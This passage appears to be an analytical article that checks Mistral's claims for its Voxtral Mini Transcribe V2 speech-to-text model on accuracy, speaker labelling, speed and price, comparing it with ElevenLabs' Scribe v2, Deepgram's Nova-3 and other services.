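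Leaving out GPT-4o Transcribe did not help Mistral, since Mistral's model beats it on AA-WER and by three points in Omi Health's test. But Mistral compared its model with one of Google's weakest options for transcription and did not mention the strong ones. Gemini 3 Pro was available in preview by December 2025, when Omi Health first tested it, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro now also scores 2.9%. Both beat Mistral's model by more than three points on the medical consultations.

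AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro was on the market by 18 February, when Artificial Analysis included it in its new test. It may have been released too late for Mistral to include in its chart. It leads Mistral's model by half a point, which is about the smallest difference AA-WER can detect.

The models Mistral left out cost more, so it could fairly say that it was comparing inexpensive models with each other. That defends its claim about price-performance, but not its separate claim to the "lowest word error rate", which has no price limit. At the time, one Hacker News user asked why Mistral compared itself only with GPT-4o mini Transcribe, and another complained of cherry-picked comparisons.

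At least in English, Mistral's own Voxtral Small, from July 2025, has a lower error rate than the new model, at 2.8% on AA-WER against 3.59%. In February it ranked third, behind Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The new model is also only slightly more accurate in English than the 2025 Voxtral Mini, which scores 3.84% on DeepInfra's servers. In the medical test the gap between the two was 0.2 points. Most of the release's gains must therefore be in speaker labels, added languages and perhaps accuracy outside English.

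### Languages other than English

Mistral's accuracy claim rested on an average over ten languages, not on English alone, so an English test can't refute it. On the ten languages that its 4% figure probably covers, its model has an average error rate of 4.05%, against 6.15% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe. Without Chinese and Japanese, where there are doubts about the scoring, the averages are 3.63% and 4.52%, and Mistral's model has the lower error rate in each of the eight remaining languages, all European. Its lead in English, 0.33 percentage points, is the smallest of the eight, so a test in English alone probably understates how well it does against OpenAI's model.

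Other research confirms that rankings in one language do little to predict rankings in another. Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, had native speakers phone an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, and collected about five hours of speech from 250 calls. They used an AI judge to measure the share of utterances in which the transcript changed the meaning or got a detail wrong, such as a name or an email address. They tested three of the rivals but no Mistral model.

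| Utterances with a serious error (%) | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scribe v2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.0 | 17.7 | 51.2 |
| Nova-3 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 52.7 |

The three are within a point of each other in English, where Scribe v2 is last, but Scribe v2 is far ahead in Mandarin. Li and Ray removed differences in number format and spelling before judging the transcripts, so GPT-4o mini Transcribe's trouble with Mandarin appears to be real. That makes Mistral's large lead over it on the Chinese part of FLEURS more believable.

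ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was much more accurate in Mandarin than the two weaker rivals, so the claim about it is harder to support. Voxtral could beat GPT-4o mini Transcribe in Mandarin and still be less accurate than Scribe v2.

The only independent comparison of Mistral and ElevenLabs in several languages tested Voxtral Realtime, not Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (López, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error rate of 6.45% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and 48.47% for Voxtral Realtime. Most of the difference came from four of the seven languages, Basque, Catalan, Galician and Turkish, which Mistral does not support. In Spanish, Portuguese and German, most of the 11 systems had similar error rates.

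Mistral could still be right that its model matches Scribe v2 in the larger European languages, where the best services are all fairly good and differ little. Nobody outside Mistral seems to have tested the two batch models against each other in those languages. A buyer with French or German recordings could find out for a few euros by sending the same hour or two of audio to both services and correcting the results by hand.

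## How well it tells speakers apart

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 was well behind the best services at identifying who said what. In a chart that Mistral published in October 2026, the model had an error rate of 30.9% on a measure that counts both wrong words and words assigned to the wrong speaker. The rate was 23.0% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and 18.6% for Mistral's replacement for the model. In February, Mistral had promoted speaker labelling as a strength of the model, using a measure that ignores the words, but by December it was arguing against such measures.

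### How a model labels speakers

The older way to label speakers is a chain of separate programs. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020), the paper for a competition on transcribing dinner parties, describes a typical one. One program finds the stretches of audio that contain speech. The next turns each stretch into a list of numbers describing the voice, and another groups stretches with similar numbers, treating each group as one person. That system was set in advance to find four speakers, the number at every party, but a commercial service usually doesn't have this number for a customer's recording.

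A single model can also write the speaker labels as part of the transcript. Mistral's technical post of 1 December 2026 describes how the successor models do this. The model receives audio in 80-millisecond slices and generates text one piece at a time. When a customer asks for speaker labels, the service inserts two special markers before the transcript. The model is trained to write speaker numbers in response to the first marker, and the start and end times of each speaker's stretch in response to the second. Because the model predicts labels in the same way as words, it can in principle use what people say as well as how they sound. For example, someone else will probably speak after the question "what's your date of birth?"

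The February announcement describes V2's output as speaker labels with start and end times, but doesn't explain how V2 assigns them. V2 may well work like its successor. Customers turn labels on with the same setting in both, but that would be equally true if V2 used a separate program to assign them.

### Diarization error rate

The traditional measure of speaker labelling is diarization error rate, or DER. A tester takes a timeline of who really spoke when, and compares it with the system's timeline:

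DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech time

All four quantities are in seconds. False speech is time when the system marks someone as talking who wasn't. The system's labels are anonymous ("speaker 1", "speaker 2"), so the tester first pairs them with the real people in whichever way gives the best result.

When two people talk at once, both voices usually count toward the diarization error rate (DER). This matters for V2 because Mistral warns that it typically transcribes only one of them. Suppose someone is always talking in an hour-long meeting, and two people talk at once for six minutes. That makes 66 minutes of speech. A system that drops the second voice misses six of them, so its DER is 9% before any other mistakes.

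For comparison, *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025) tested five specialised systems. The best, from the company PyannoteAI, had an average DER of 11.2%, and DiariZen, a free alternative, had 13.3%. Missed speech was the largest source of error, followed by confusion between speakers, which was worst in recordings with many people.

### Mistral's February claim

Mistral averaged V2's DER over six test sets:

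| Test set | Material |
| --- | --- |
| Switchboard | Phone conversations between strangers |
| CallHome | Phone calls, mostly to family and friends |
| AMI-IHM | Meetings, recorded through each person's headset |
| AMI-SDM | The same meetings, recorded through one distant microphone |
| SBCSAE | Everyday American conversations |
| TalkBank | Conversations in German, Spanish, English, Chinese and Japanese |

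The results appeared as a chart of DER against price. The accompanying text included a claim of "significant improvements" in diarization but no scores, and it named rivals only in comparisons of transcription accuracy and speed.

The TalkBank set probably also consists of phone calls, because the TalkBank archive distributes CallHome recordings in the same five languages. If so, half of the average comes from phone calls, most of which have two speakers. That makes the average a reasonable test for a call centre, but a rather easy one for a company that wants minutes of its meetings.

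Mistral also did not explain how it treated overlapping speech, which some testers leave out of the calculation. If Mistral left it out, the average would not reflect the one weakness in speaker labelling that the company admitted in its announcement.

### Counting words instead of seconds

A person reading a transcript sees words, not seconds. The CHiME-6 organisers therefore scored entries on cpWER, the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate. The tester calculates it as follows:

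1. Join everything each real speaker said into one text, and everything under each of the system's labels into another.
2. Pair the labels with the speakers, count the word errors in each pair, and add them up.
3. Do this for every possible pairing and keep the lowest total.
4. Divide by the number of words in the correct transcript.

If the system finds too many or too few speakers, the tester adds empty texts until the numbers match. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since eight labels can be matched to eight speakers in 40,320 ways. *MeetEval* (2023) presents a free scoring program that avoids this by comparing each label with each speaker once (64 comparisons for eight speakers) and then using a standard matching algorithm to find the best combination.

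The same transcript can score very differently on the two measures. In an invented call to a bank, for example, the service gets every word right but attributes the agent's last sentence to the caller.

| Words | Seconds | Who spoke | Service's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| can you read me the number | 2 | Agent | Speaker 1 |
| seven three nine zero two five eight one one six | 11 | Caller | Speaker 2 |
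| sorry that account is closed | 2 | Agent | Speaker 2 |

Two of the 15 seconds have the wrong speaker, so the DER is 13%, the same as DiariZen's average. For cpWER, the better pairing matches speaker 1 with the agent and speaker 2 with the caller. The agent's text is then missing five words and the caller's has five extra, for a total of ten errors, compared with 20 for the opposite pairing. The correct transcript has 21 words, so the cpWER is 10/21, or 48%.

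The transcript wrongly shows the caller saying that the account is closed. This error adds little to DER because the sentence was short and the caller read the number slowly. cpWER counts every misplaced word twice, once where it is missing and once where it doesn't belong.

### The October chart

When Mistral released the Voxtral 3 family, it published cpWER instead of DER, and included the old model for comparison.

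| Model | Average cpWER (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6 |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0 |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3 |
| Scribe v2 | 23.0 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4 |

V2 makes about a third more errors than Scribe v2 and two-thirds more than Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. Four of the five test sets were also in the February average: Switchboard, CallHome and the two versions of AMI. The fifth is AISHELL-4, a set of Mandarin meetings. Mistral used 30-minute versions of the meetings so that more services could process them.

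Mistral's own chart puts Scribe v2 well ahead of Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, which is fairly strong evidence that Scribe v2 is better at telling speakers apart. Mistral did benefit from a poor score for V2, because it wanted customers to move to its new models, but it had no reason to flatter Scribe v2, which it had claimed to match in February.

Misheard words account for some of the 30.9%. The *Voxtral Realtime* paper reports a plain word error rate of about 12% for V2 on short clips from Switchboard and CallHome. If V2 had labelled every speaker on those calls correctly and still had a 12% error rate, its error rate on the three sets of meetings would have to average about 43% to bring the overall figure to 30.9%. The real gap is probably smaller, but V2's labelled transcripts are likely to be much better for phone calls than for meetings.

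Misheard words on phone calls probably don't explain much of the gap to Scribe v2 either. Scribe v2 Realtime, the streaming version, had the same error rate as Voxtral V2 on the Switchboard clips and a rate 0.9 points lower on CallHome. Scribe v2 itself, the batch version, may do better, but most of the 7.9-point gap presumably comes from wrong labels, dropped overlapping speech and the meetings.

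### The case against timing

In its December post, Mistral wrote that measures based on the transcript are better than timing-based measures such as DER. *Once more Diarization* (2024) had already chosen the transcript-based cpWER over DER, because DER does not account for what people said and can miss mix-ups between people who are talking at the same time.

In *DER vs. cpWER*, published by the rival AssemblyAI in July 2026, Oexle, Kondrat and Yoshioka transcribed 30 seconds of an AMI meeting by hand, with every word correct and under the right speaker. When they grouped each person's sentences into readable paragraphs, the DER was 51.5%, because the paragraphs spanned silent pauses and DER counted the silence as false speech. When they split the same transcript at every quarter-second pause, the DER was 0.3%. The cpWER was zero both times.

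They found the same problem in real output from AssemblyAI's own model on a full meeting. Transcription services mostly return words with speaker labels, so the tester has to decide how long a pause can be before one stretch of speech becomes two. The DER was 47.8% with a limit of a quarter of a second and 14.5% with a limit of three seconds, while actual confusion between speakers stayed at around 1% throughout.

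How the reference labels laughter can also distort DER. On a clip where the whole room laughs at a joke, Oexle and colleagues got a DER of 23.4% when the reference counted laughter as speech and 1.1% when it didn't.

AssemblyAI has an interest here, since its model's tightly timed words do badly under the quarter-second rule. Its post's title, which says DER "ranks systems backwards", is too strong. *DiaScriber* (2026) reports DER and cpWER for three models on nine test sets, and the two measures rank the models in the same order on eight of them. But all three models were built to transcribe and label speakers together, and the measures are more likely to disagree when systems handle timing differently. In *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026), the free model VibeVoice-ASR has a DER of 6.77% on AISHELL-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 36.07%, yet their cpWERs are almost equal, at 24.99% and 25.11%.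 Gemini's timestamps were probably poor, which a reader of the transcript would hardly notice.

cpWER has the opposite blind spot. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that it ignores timing errors altogether. *DiaScriber* includes a striking case, a model called MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize that had a cpWER of 35.2% on one private test set. On a stricter version of the measure, which accepts a word only if it comes at roughly the right time, the error rate was 97.2%. Somebody making subtitles, or measuring how long each person talked, needs the times to be right and shouldn't rely on cpWER alone.

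So a low DER in the February announcement would not show that V2 was good at attributing words. The score would also depend on how Mistral converted each rival's output into timed stretches, which the announcement doesn't explain. The chart's DER scores could still be accurate, because a system can get the timeline mostly right while losing short replies and interruptions. But the October figures are a better guide for a customer who wants to know who said what.

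### Evidence from outside Mistral

V2's score can't safely be compared with cpWERs from other studies, even on the same material. *DiaScriber* reports a cpWER of 71.7% and a DER of 119.6% for VibeVoice-ASR on AMI meetings (false speech can push DER above 100%). *SoulX-Transcriber* reports 28.82% and 13.4% for the same model on the distant-microphone version of AMI. The first study gave the model whole long recordings and the second gave it short groups of utterances, which may explain most of the difference.

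*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* provides outside support for Scribe v2's strong result. Scribe v2 had the lowest cpWER in a comparison that included AssemblyAI and Deepgram, but it lost that lead when systems also had to recognise the same person from one meeting to the next. The study did not include Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2.

By 24 November 2026, Artificial Analysis had added to its leaderboard a Diarization Index based partly on private conversations. The index uses a third measure, word diarization error rate, which is the share of words in the correct transcript that the service failed to put under the right speaker. In the bank call above, that is five words out of 21, or 24%. The measure doesn't depend on timing, and it counts a misplaced word once instead of twice.

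On release day, one Hacker News user tried V2 on an English podcast. The model split one host into two speakers for a few sentences near the start, and the user called the rest "flawless". Podcasts are usually among the easier recordings, with good microphones and few interruptions, so this result is consistent with a much higher error rate in meetings. If software uses the labels to list participants or add up speaking time, even a brief split will make it report a person who doesn't exist. Oexle and colleagues recommend checking the number of speakers separately for this reason.

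## Whether it runs three times faster than Scribe v2

Between October and December 2026, independent measurements put Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 at 1.1 to 1.6 times the speed of Scribe v2, well short of the three times Mistral claimed. The claim may still have been true in February, because either company could have changed its servers since then. Nobody outside Mistral seems to have published a comparison from that time. Deepgram's Nova-3 was several times faster than both.

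### What "faster" refers to

Speed can mean how long a customer waits for the transcript of a finished recording, how far live text lags behind a speaker, or how many recordings a service can work on at once. Mistral's claim that V2 "processes audio approximately 3x faster" than Scribe v2 is about finished recordings, since both are batch models. Companies normally use "three times faster" to mean a third of the waiting time, though taken literally it could mean four times as fast.

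The delay setting of under 200 milliseconds in the same announcement is for Voxtral Realtime, not V2. Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 0.14 seconds for ElevenLabs' streaming model, Scribe v2 Realtime, in June 2026, but that figure includes network delay, so it isn't comparable with Mistral's setting. Neither number helps predict how long a batch model takes to transcribe an hour of audio.

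Mistral gave no details of its speed test in the announcement, such as how long the recordings were, where the test computer was, how busy the servers were, or whether Mistral had asked for speaker labels.

### The speed factor

Artificial Analysis reports the speed of a batch service as a speed factor:

speed factor = length of the recording / time until the service returns the transcript

A service that transcribes ten minutes of audio in five seconds has a speed factor of 120. The measured time includes the time the data spends on the network, as it would for a customer. The firm times each service four times a day at random moments and publishes the median over the past seven days. A few very slow requests therefore barely affect the figure, though a customer would notice them.

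Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* showed these speed factors on 24 November 2026. The last column converts them into the time needed to transcribe a one-hour recording.

| Service | Speed factor | Wait for one hour of audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 564.4 | 6 seconds |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 105.1 | 34 seconds |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 100.1 | 36 seconds |
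| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 85.5 | 42 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 71.9 | 50 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.2 | 53 seconds |

Voxtral V2 was about 1.2 times as fast as Scribe v2, which saves eight seconds on an hour of audio. Scribe v2 would have had to take 103 seconds for Voxtral V2 to be three times as fast.

The test recordings are ten minutes long, according to *Microsoft Released MAI-Transcribe-2* (van Weelie, 2026), so the waiting times were calculated by assuming that an hour of audio takes six times as long. A service that transcribes pieces of a long recording simultaneously could finish an hour of audio sooner than the table shows.

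Nova-3 was more than five times as fast as V2 but less accurate. Mistral had not claimed that V2 was faster than Nova-3.

These figures measure the speed of a service, which depends on its servers as well as its model. On the same day, OpenAI's freely downloadable Whisper Large v3 had a speed factor of 288.9 on Together AI's servers and 2.7 on Replicate's. At those speeds, an hour of audio would take about 12 seconds on Together AI and 22 minutes on Replicate. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* measures efficiency with a similar ratio, the inverse real-time factor. When a tester runs every model on the same hardware, that ratio comes much closer to measuring the speed of the model. Nobody outside Mistral can easily run such a test on V2, because its weights are closed.

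### How the gap changed

Copies of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from different days show how the figures moved. The Chinese edition, *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, has the figures for 27 October. The Japanese edition, *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, has those for 17 November, and the Korean edition, *음성 텍스트 변환 AI 모델 및 제공업체 리더보드*, has those for 21 November. The 2 December figures are on Artificial Analysis's page about Whisper.

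| Date (2026) | V2 | Scribe v2 | V2 / Scribe v2 | Nova-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 October | 84.8 | 69.5 | 1.2 | 571.9 |
| 17 November | 86.2 | 52.8 | 1.6 | 372.9 |
| 21 November | 95.4 | 89.8 | 1.1 | 408.6 |
| 24 November | 105.1 | 85.5 | 1.2 | 564.4 |
| 2 December | 105.1 | 98.9 | 1.1 | 827.3 |

Scribe v2's speed factor rose by 70% in four days, and Nova-3's more than doubled in about two weeks. The testing probably didn't cause these swings, because AssemblyAI's Universal stayed between 100 and 105 on all five dates. Universal was faster than V2 on the first three of those dates, so V2's second place on 24 November is weak evidence of its usual rank.

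V2's figure did not change between 24 November and 2 December, while almost every other figure on the page did. Two seven-day medians taken eight days apart share no measurements, so an exact match would be unlikely. Artificial Analysis had probably stopped timing V2, which Mistral had already deprecated. If so, the last ratio in the table compares a new measurement of Scribe v2 with an old one of V2.

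There is much less evidence from the months just after the release. Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2 April 2026) reports that a new Microsoft model, with a speed factor of about 69, was the fastest of the five most accurate models. Scribe v2 was the most accurate of those five, so its speed factor must have been lower. For Mistral's threefold ratio to hold at V2's late-November speed, Scribe v2 would have had to run at about 35. The April report is compatible with that, but it is weak evidence because it gives only an upper limit for Scribe v2 and no speed for V2.

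By early September, Scribe v2 had a speed factor of 53.2 on the leaderboard, according to Build Fast with AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Review* (2026). Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 would have needed a speed factor of about 160 to be three times as fast, but its highest figure in the table is 105.1.

### What could reconcile three with 1.2

The simplest possibility is that one or both services changed speed. Companies can add hardware or rewrite the software around a model without changing the model's name. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) put that model's speed factor at about 276. By late October it had fallen to 80, a larger change than this explanation requires. If Scribe v2 ran at around 35 in February and ElevenLabs later sped it up, Mistral's claim was accurate at first and later became outdated.

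Server load could have a similar effect. A newly released model has few customers competing for its servers, so V2 may have been unusually fast when Mistral timed it. Load may also explain why ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 sped up from 52.8 to 98.9 between 17 November and 2 December, while its successor, Scribe v3, slowed from 74.3 to 57.0. Customers moving from the old model to the new one would produce this pattern, but so would ElevenLabs moving hardware between the two.

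The length of the recordings matters because part of the wait is the same for every request, however short the audio. The effect is clearest in tests on short clips. Superwhisper (2026), which makes a dictation app, sent Scribe v2 clips from eight data sets and got transcripts back in 0.86 seconds, which was only 4.3 to 20 times as fast as the audio would play, depending on the data set. In Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks*, Nova-3 averages 23 times playing speed and Scribe v2 averages 14, so Nova-3 is 1.6 times as fast, compared with 6.6 times as fast on the Artificial Analysis test of 24 November.

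So a ratio measured on one length of recording can be badly wrong for another. It is harder to make this account for Mistral's ratio, though. Suppose

wait = fixed delay + length of the recording / processing rate

At the 24 November speeds, V2 takes 5.7 seconds to transcribe a ten-minute recording and Scribe v2 takes 7.0 seconds. Superwhisper's result suggests that Scribe v2's fixed delay is under 0.9 seconds, so at least 6.1 seconds of its time grows with the recording's length. For V2 to approach three times the speed of Scribe v2 on very long recordings, only 2.0 to 2.3 seconds of its time could grow with length, and the other 3.4 to 3.7 seconds would have to be fixed delay. It is possible that V2 is fast on a three-hour hearing but oddly slow on a ten-second voice note, but no other evidence suggests this.

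Timing the models on short clips could also produce a ratio of three. If Mistral used FLEURS, the set of short read sentences behind its accuracy claim, V2 would have had to return each sentence in about 0.3 seconds to be three times as fast as Superwhisper's 0.86 seconds. That ratio would be easier to reach if the test computer were close to Mistral's servers and far from ElevenLabs', because the network can take up much of the wait on short clips. A customer with hour-long recordings would see little of this advantage.

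Speaker labels might also explain why Mistral's ratio is higher. Artificial Analysis times requests with speaker labels separately, so its ordinary speed figures presumably come from requests without them. If Mistral turned labels on in its own test, and they slowed Scribe v2 more than V2, the ratio would have been higher. V2's successors write the labels as part of the transcript, which adds only a little text. A service that uses a separate program to compare voices has to process the audio again, but it is unclear whether ElevenLabs does this.

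Of these explanations, the most likely seems to be that one of the services has changed since February, because such changes are common and large. But Mistral may also have picked a favourable test.

### Who would notice

V2 would transcribe an hour-long meeting in 34 seconds and Scribe v2 in 42. Few people would choose a service to save eight seconds, particularly if another program then takes time to write a summary. If Scribe v2 really took three times as long as V2, the saving would be more than a minute per meeting, which would be a better reason to choose V2. But if waiting time were the main concern, Nova-3 would be the obvious choice among the services Mistral named.

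Accuracy can matter more than speed even to someone in a hurry. On the Artificial Analysis accuracy test, V2 made roughly 120 more errors per hour of speech than Scribe v2. Correcting those by hand will take far more than eight seconds.

When a company processes an archive overnight, the speed of a single request hardly matters. Sending 1,000 one-hour recordings to V2 one after another would take nine and a half hours, but sending 20 at a time would take about half an hour, if each request ran as fast as it does alone. Scribe v2 would take about 35 minutes with 20 at a time, and 18 minutes with 40. Which service finished first would therefore depend on how many simultaneous requests each company allows, which Mistral's claim does not cover.

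### A test that would settle it

A fair test would send the same files to both services and time each request from the start of the upload to the arrival of the complete transcript. The files should range from ten seconds to three hours, Voxtral's limit, to separate the fixed delay from the processing rate. The tester should alternate between the services to test both under the same network conditions, and repeat the requests at different times of day for at least a week, from both Europe and the United States. Half the requests should ask for speaker labels. The tester should publish the slowest times as well as the median, because customers care about both.

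Anyone could run this test for as long as Mistral keeps V2 available, but it would show only how the services compare when it is run. Mistral would have to publish its original timings and settings for anyone to check whether the claim was true in February. The next best evidence would be Artificial Analysis's chart of speed factors over time, if the firm was already timing both services that month.

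## What a minute of transcription costs

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 cost $0.18 an hour, roughly one-fifth less than Scribe v2's usual price of $0.22, not one-fifth as much. Some transcription services were cheaper still. For English recordings that somebody will correct by hand, Scribe v2 is cheaper overall because it leaves fewer errors to fix.

### The "lowest price point"

Artificial Analysis converts each service's price to a cost per 1,000 minutes of audio. Its leaderboard listed these figures on 24 November 2026, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

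| Service | Per 1,000 minutes | Per hour | 10,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo on Groq | $0.67 | $0.04 | $400 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | $2.50 | $0.15 | $1,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.51 | $0.15 | $1,510 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $3.00 | $0.18 | $1,800 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $3.00 | $0.18 | $1,800 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $3.67 | $0.22 | $2,200 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | $4.30 | $0.26 | $2,580 |

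Two of the five rivals Mistral named cost less than V2, and another costs the same. Groq, which runs openly available models on chips it designed, charges less than a quarter of V2's price for a version of OpenAI's Whisper.

All of these models were on sale in February, but some prices may have changed since. On the day V2 came out, a Hacker News user gave Amazon's transcription price as $0.024 per minute, or $24 per 1,000 minutes. By November, Artificial Analysis listed it at $6 per 1,000. V2 was cheaper than AssemblyAI's Universal in February only if AssemblyAI later cut its price by more than a sixth. That is possible, but it wouldn't change how V2's price compares with that of Whisper on Groq.

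Mistral's own earlier price also weakens the claim. In July 2025 VentureBeat reported that the first Voxtral models would cost $0.001 per minute, a third of V2's price. The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model with lower costs* gives that as a "starting at" price and reports Mistral's claim that its transcription model beat Whisper at less than half the cost. OpenAI's Whisper service costs $0.006 per minute, so "less than half" would greatly understate the saving if the model cost $0.001. The transcription model may therefore have cost a little more than the starting price. Either way, Mistral did not withdraw the older model until months after V2 came out.

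The old model offered less for the money. VentureBeat reported that it supported eight languages and could transcribe up to 30 minutes of audio, compared with three hours for V2. Mistral presented speaker labels as new in V2.

Universal is 17% cheaper than V2, and its English error rate is only about 0.2 points higher, which is too small a gap to rely on. Mistral's price claim is therefore hard to defend even if it is read generously to mean that nobody offered the same accuracy for less, which is a possible reading because Mistral paired it with a claim about the lowest error rate.

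### How services charge

A price per minute makes services easy to compare, but several of them don't bill that way.

Some services charge by the token, a small unit of text or sound. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* page, for a model newer than the one Mistral named, lists a price of $0.0045 but notes that the bill depends on the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis works out a price per minute for such services by transcribing a sample of audio and checking what the provider charges. A customer whose speakers talk faster than those in the sample will probably pay more. The price also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs $18.15 per 1,000 minutes when set to reason at length and $7.72 when set to reason briefly. These variations make the one-cent difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Universal meaningless.

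Other services charge for computing time. The hosting company fal.ai, for example, offers a Whisper service at $0.00125 per second of computing. At ten times playing speed, a minute of audio takes six seconds to process and costs $0.0075. At 25 times, it costs $0.003, the same as V2, so the service is cheaper than V2 only if it runs faster than that. A Hacker News user who asked whether V2's $0.003 was for a minute of audio or a minute of computing wrongly thought the fal.ai service was far cheaper than any competitor at 10 to 25 times playing speed.

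V2 charges by the length of the audio, so processing speed doesn't affect the bill. The same user suggested lowering the bill by speeding up the recording before sending it. Speeding it up 1.5 times would cut the bill by a third, but would probably make the transcript less accurate.

Rounding matters for short clips. Google Cloud measures audio in one-second steps, according to its *Speech-to-Text pricing*. Under that rule, a ten-second voice note would cost $0.0005 at V2's rate, but it would cost six times as much if the provider rounded up to a full minute. For an hour-long meeting, rounding up would add at most one minute to the 60. Google also charges for a processed recording that returns an empty transcript, but not when a server error stops the processing.

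Google bills each channel of a recording separately, which doubles the price of transcribing a phone call stored with one speaker on each channel. It also charges less for jobs that can wait. Discounts of this kind are common, but list prices don't include them.

Advertised prices that begin with "from" usually apply to large customers. Speechmatics advertises its Melia model "from $0.12/hr" in *How We Compare*, while Artificial Analysis lists it at $4.00 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.24 an hour.

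A customer may have to pay more to keep recordings in one region. Opper, a company that resells access to AI models, lists Mistral's V2 at $0.0033 per minute if the audio stays in the EU and $0.003 if it can go elsewhere. The 10% difference would add $180 to the bill for transcribing 10,000 hours of audio. It's unclear whether Mistral charged its direct customers the same premium in February.

### "One-fifth the cost" of Scribe v2

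Mistral's claim implies that Scribe v2 cost $0.015 per minute, or $0.90 an hour. ElevenLabs released Scribe v2 about three weeks before Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, and *Introducing Scribe v2* gives no price. The closest official figures are in ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text* guide from October 2025, when the current model was Scribe v1. At that time, ElevenLabs sold transcription through monthly plans that each included a number of hours.

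| Plan | Price per month | Hours included | Price per included hour | Multiple of V2's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starter | $5 | 12.5 | $0.40 | 2.2 |
| Creator | $22 | 62.9 | $0.35 | 1.9 |
| Pro | $99 | 300 | $0.33 | 1.8 |
| Scale | $330 | 1,100 | $0.30 | 1.7 |
| Business | $1,320 | 6,000 | $0.22 | 1.2 |

Customers who ran out of hours could buy more on every plan except Starter. Creator had the highest rate for extra hours, at $0.48 an hour, just over half of $0.90.

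These rates probably still applied when V2 came out. Metronome's *ElevenLabs* page, dated 8 January 2026, lists the same five monthly prices, and Phil Collective's *ElevenLabs Pricing in 2026* lists the first four unchanged on 26 February. Scribe v2 may have been cheaper for small customers than the table shows. MindStudio, a reseller that added the model in March, lists a flat $0.22 an hour on its *Scribe v2* page.

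Optional extras add to the price of Scribe v2. LLM Reference's *Using Scribe v2 on ElevenLabs API*, a third-party guide from June, lists $0.05 an hour for key terms (the equivalent of Mistral's context biasing) and $0.07 an hour for entity detection, which finds things like names and card numbers in the transcript. Adding both to the highest rate in the October guide gives $0.60 an hour, or 3.3 times the price of Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2.

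Transcription cost much more through ElevenLabs' website than through its API. According to Flexprice's *The Complete Guide to ElevenLabs Plans Overages and Usage Based Pricing*, the free plan included two and a half hours through the API but only 12 minutes through the website. If the paid plans had the same ratio, an hour on Starter would have cost $5.00 through the website, which is 28 times V2's price and no closer to the claim.

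Some customers would have paid ElevenLabs five times as much, because they would have left most of a plan unused. Someone with 1,000 minutes of audio a month (16 hours and 40 minutes) would have needed its $22 Creator plan, while V2 would have cost $3. Under the October rates, the cheapest suitable plan cost at least five times as much as V2 for anyone who transcribed less than about five and a half hours a month, or between 12.5 and 24 hours. Above 24 hours, the ratio stayed below five. The comparison is a little unfair even for the small customers, because ElevenLabs' plans also included synthetic voices and other products.

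The phrase seems more likely to have been a slip. V2's $0.18 is 18% below Scribe v2's $0.22, so "one-fifth cheaper" would have been about right, and somebody may have changed that to "one-fifth the cost". This is only a guess, but no listed rate for Scribe v2 supports the published wording.

### A bill for 10,000 hours

A company with 10,000 hours of recorded calls would pay $1,800 to transcribe them with V2. Scribe v2 would cost $2,200 at the October rates if the company sent all the calls in one month, with $1,320 for the Business plan and $880 for 4,000 extra hours.

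Spreading the same work over a year would have cost more with ElevenLabs. At 833 hours a month, the cheapest choice was the Pro plan plus 533 extra hours at $0.40 each, or about $3,750 for the year. That is twice V2's price, which doesn't depend on volume. If ElevenLabs already charged everyone a flat $0.22 an hour, as MindStudio did, the year would also have cost $2,200.

Speaker labels probably add nothing to the price of either service. Mistral listed them as a feature of V2 and mentioned no surcharge. ElevenLabs did the same for Scribe v2, and its *Flexible pricing for your needs* page from November 2026 lists extra charges only for key terms and transcript editing. Speechmatics, a rival with an incentive to point out ElevenLabs' extra fees, mentions only the one for key terms.

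AssemblyAI's Universal would cost $1,500 without labels. With labels, it would still be cheaper than V2 if they added less than three cents an hour.

Charges for key terms can change which service is cheapest. Judging by its announcement, Mistral included up to 100 key terms in V2's price, while ElevenLabs' charge for them would raise the Scribe v2 bill to $2,700. In June 2026 AssemblyAI listed a charge of $0.05 an hour for key terms. If that charge applied to Universal in February, Universal's bill would rise to $2,000, and V2 would be the cheapest of the three. By July AssemblyAI was advertising a batch price of $0.21 an hour without add-ons, which comes to $2,100. Price was therefore a stronger reason to choose V2 for a company that needed its product names spelled correctly than for one that only wanted plain text.

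### The price-performance frontier

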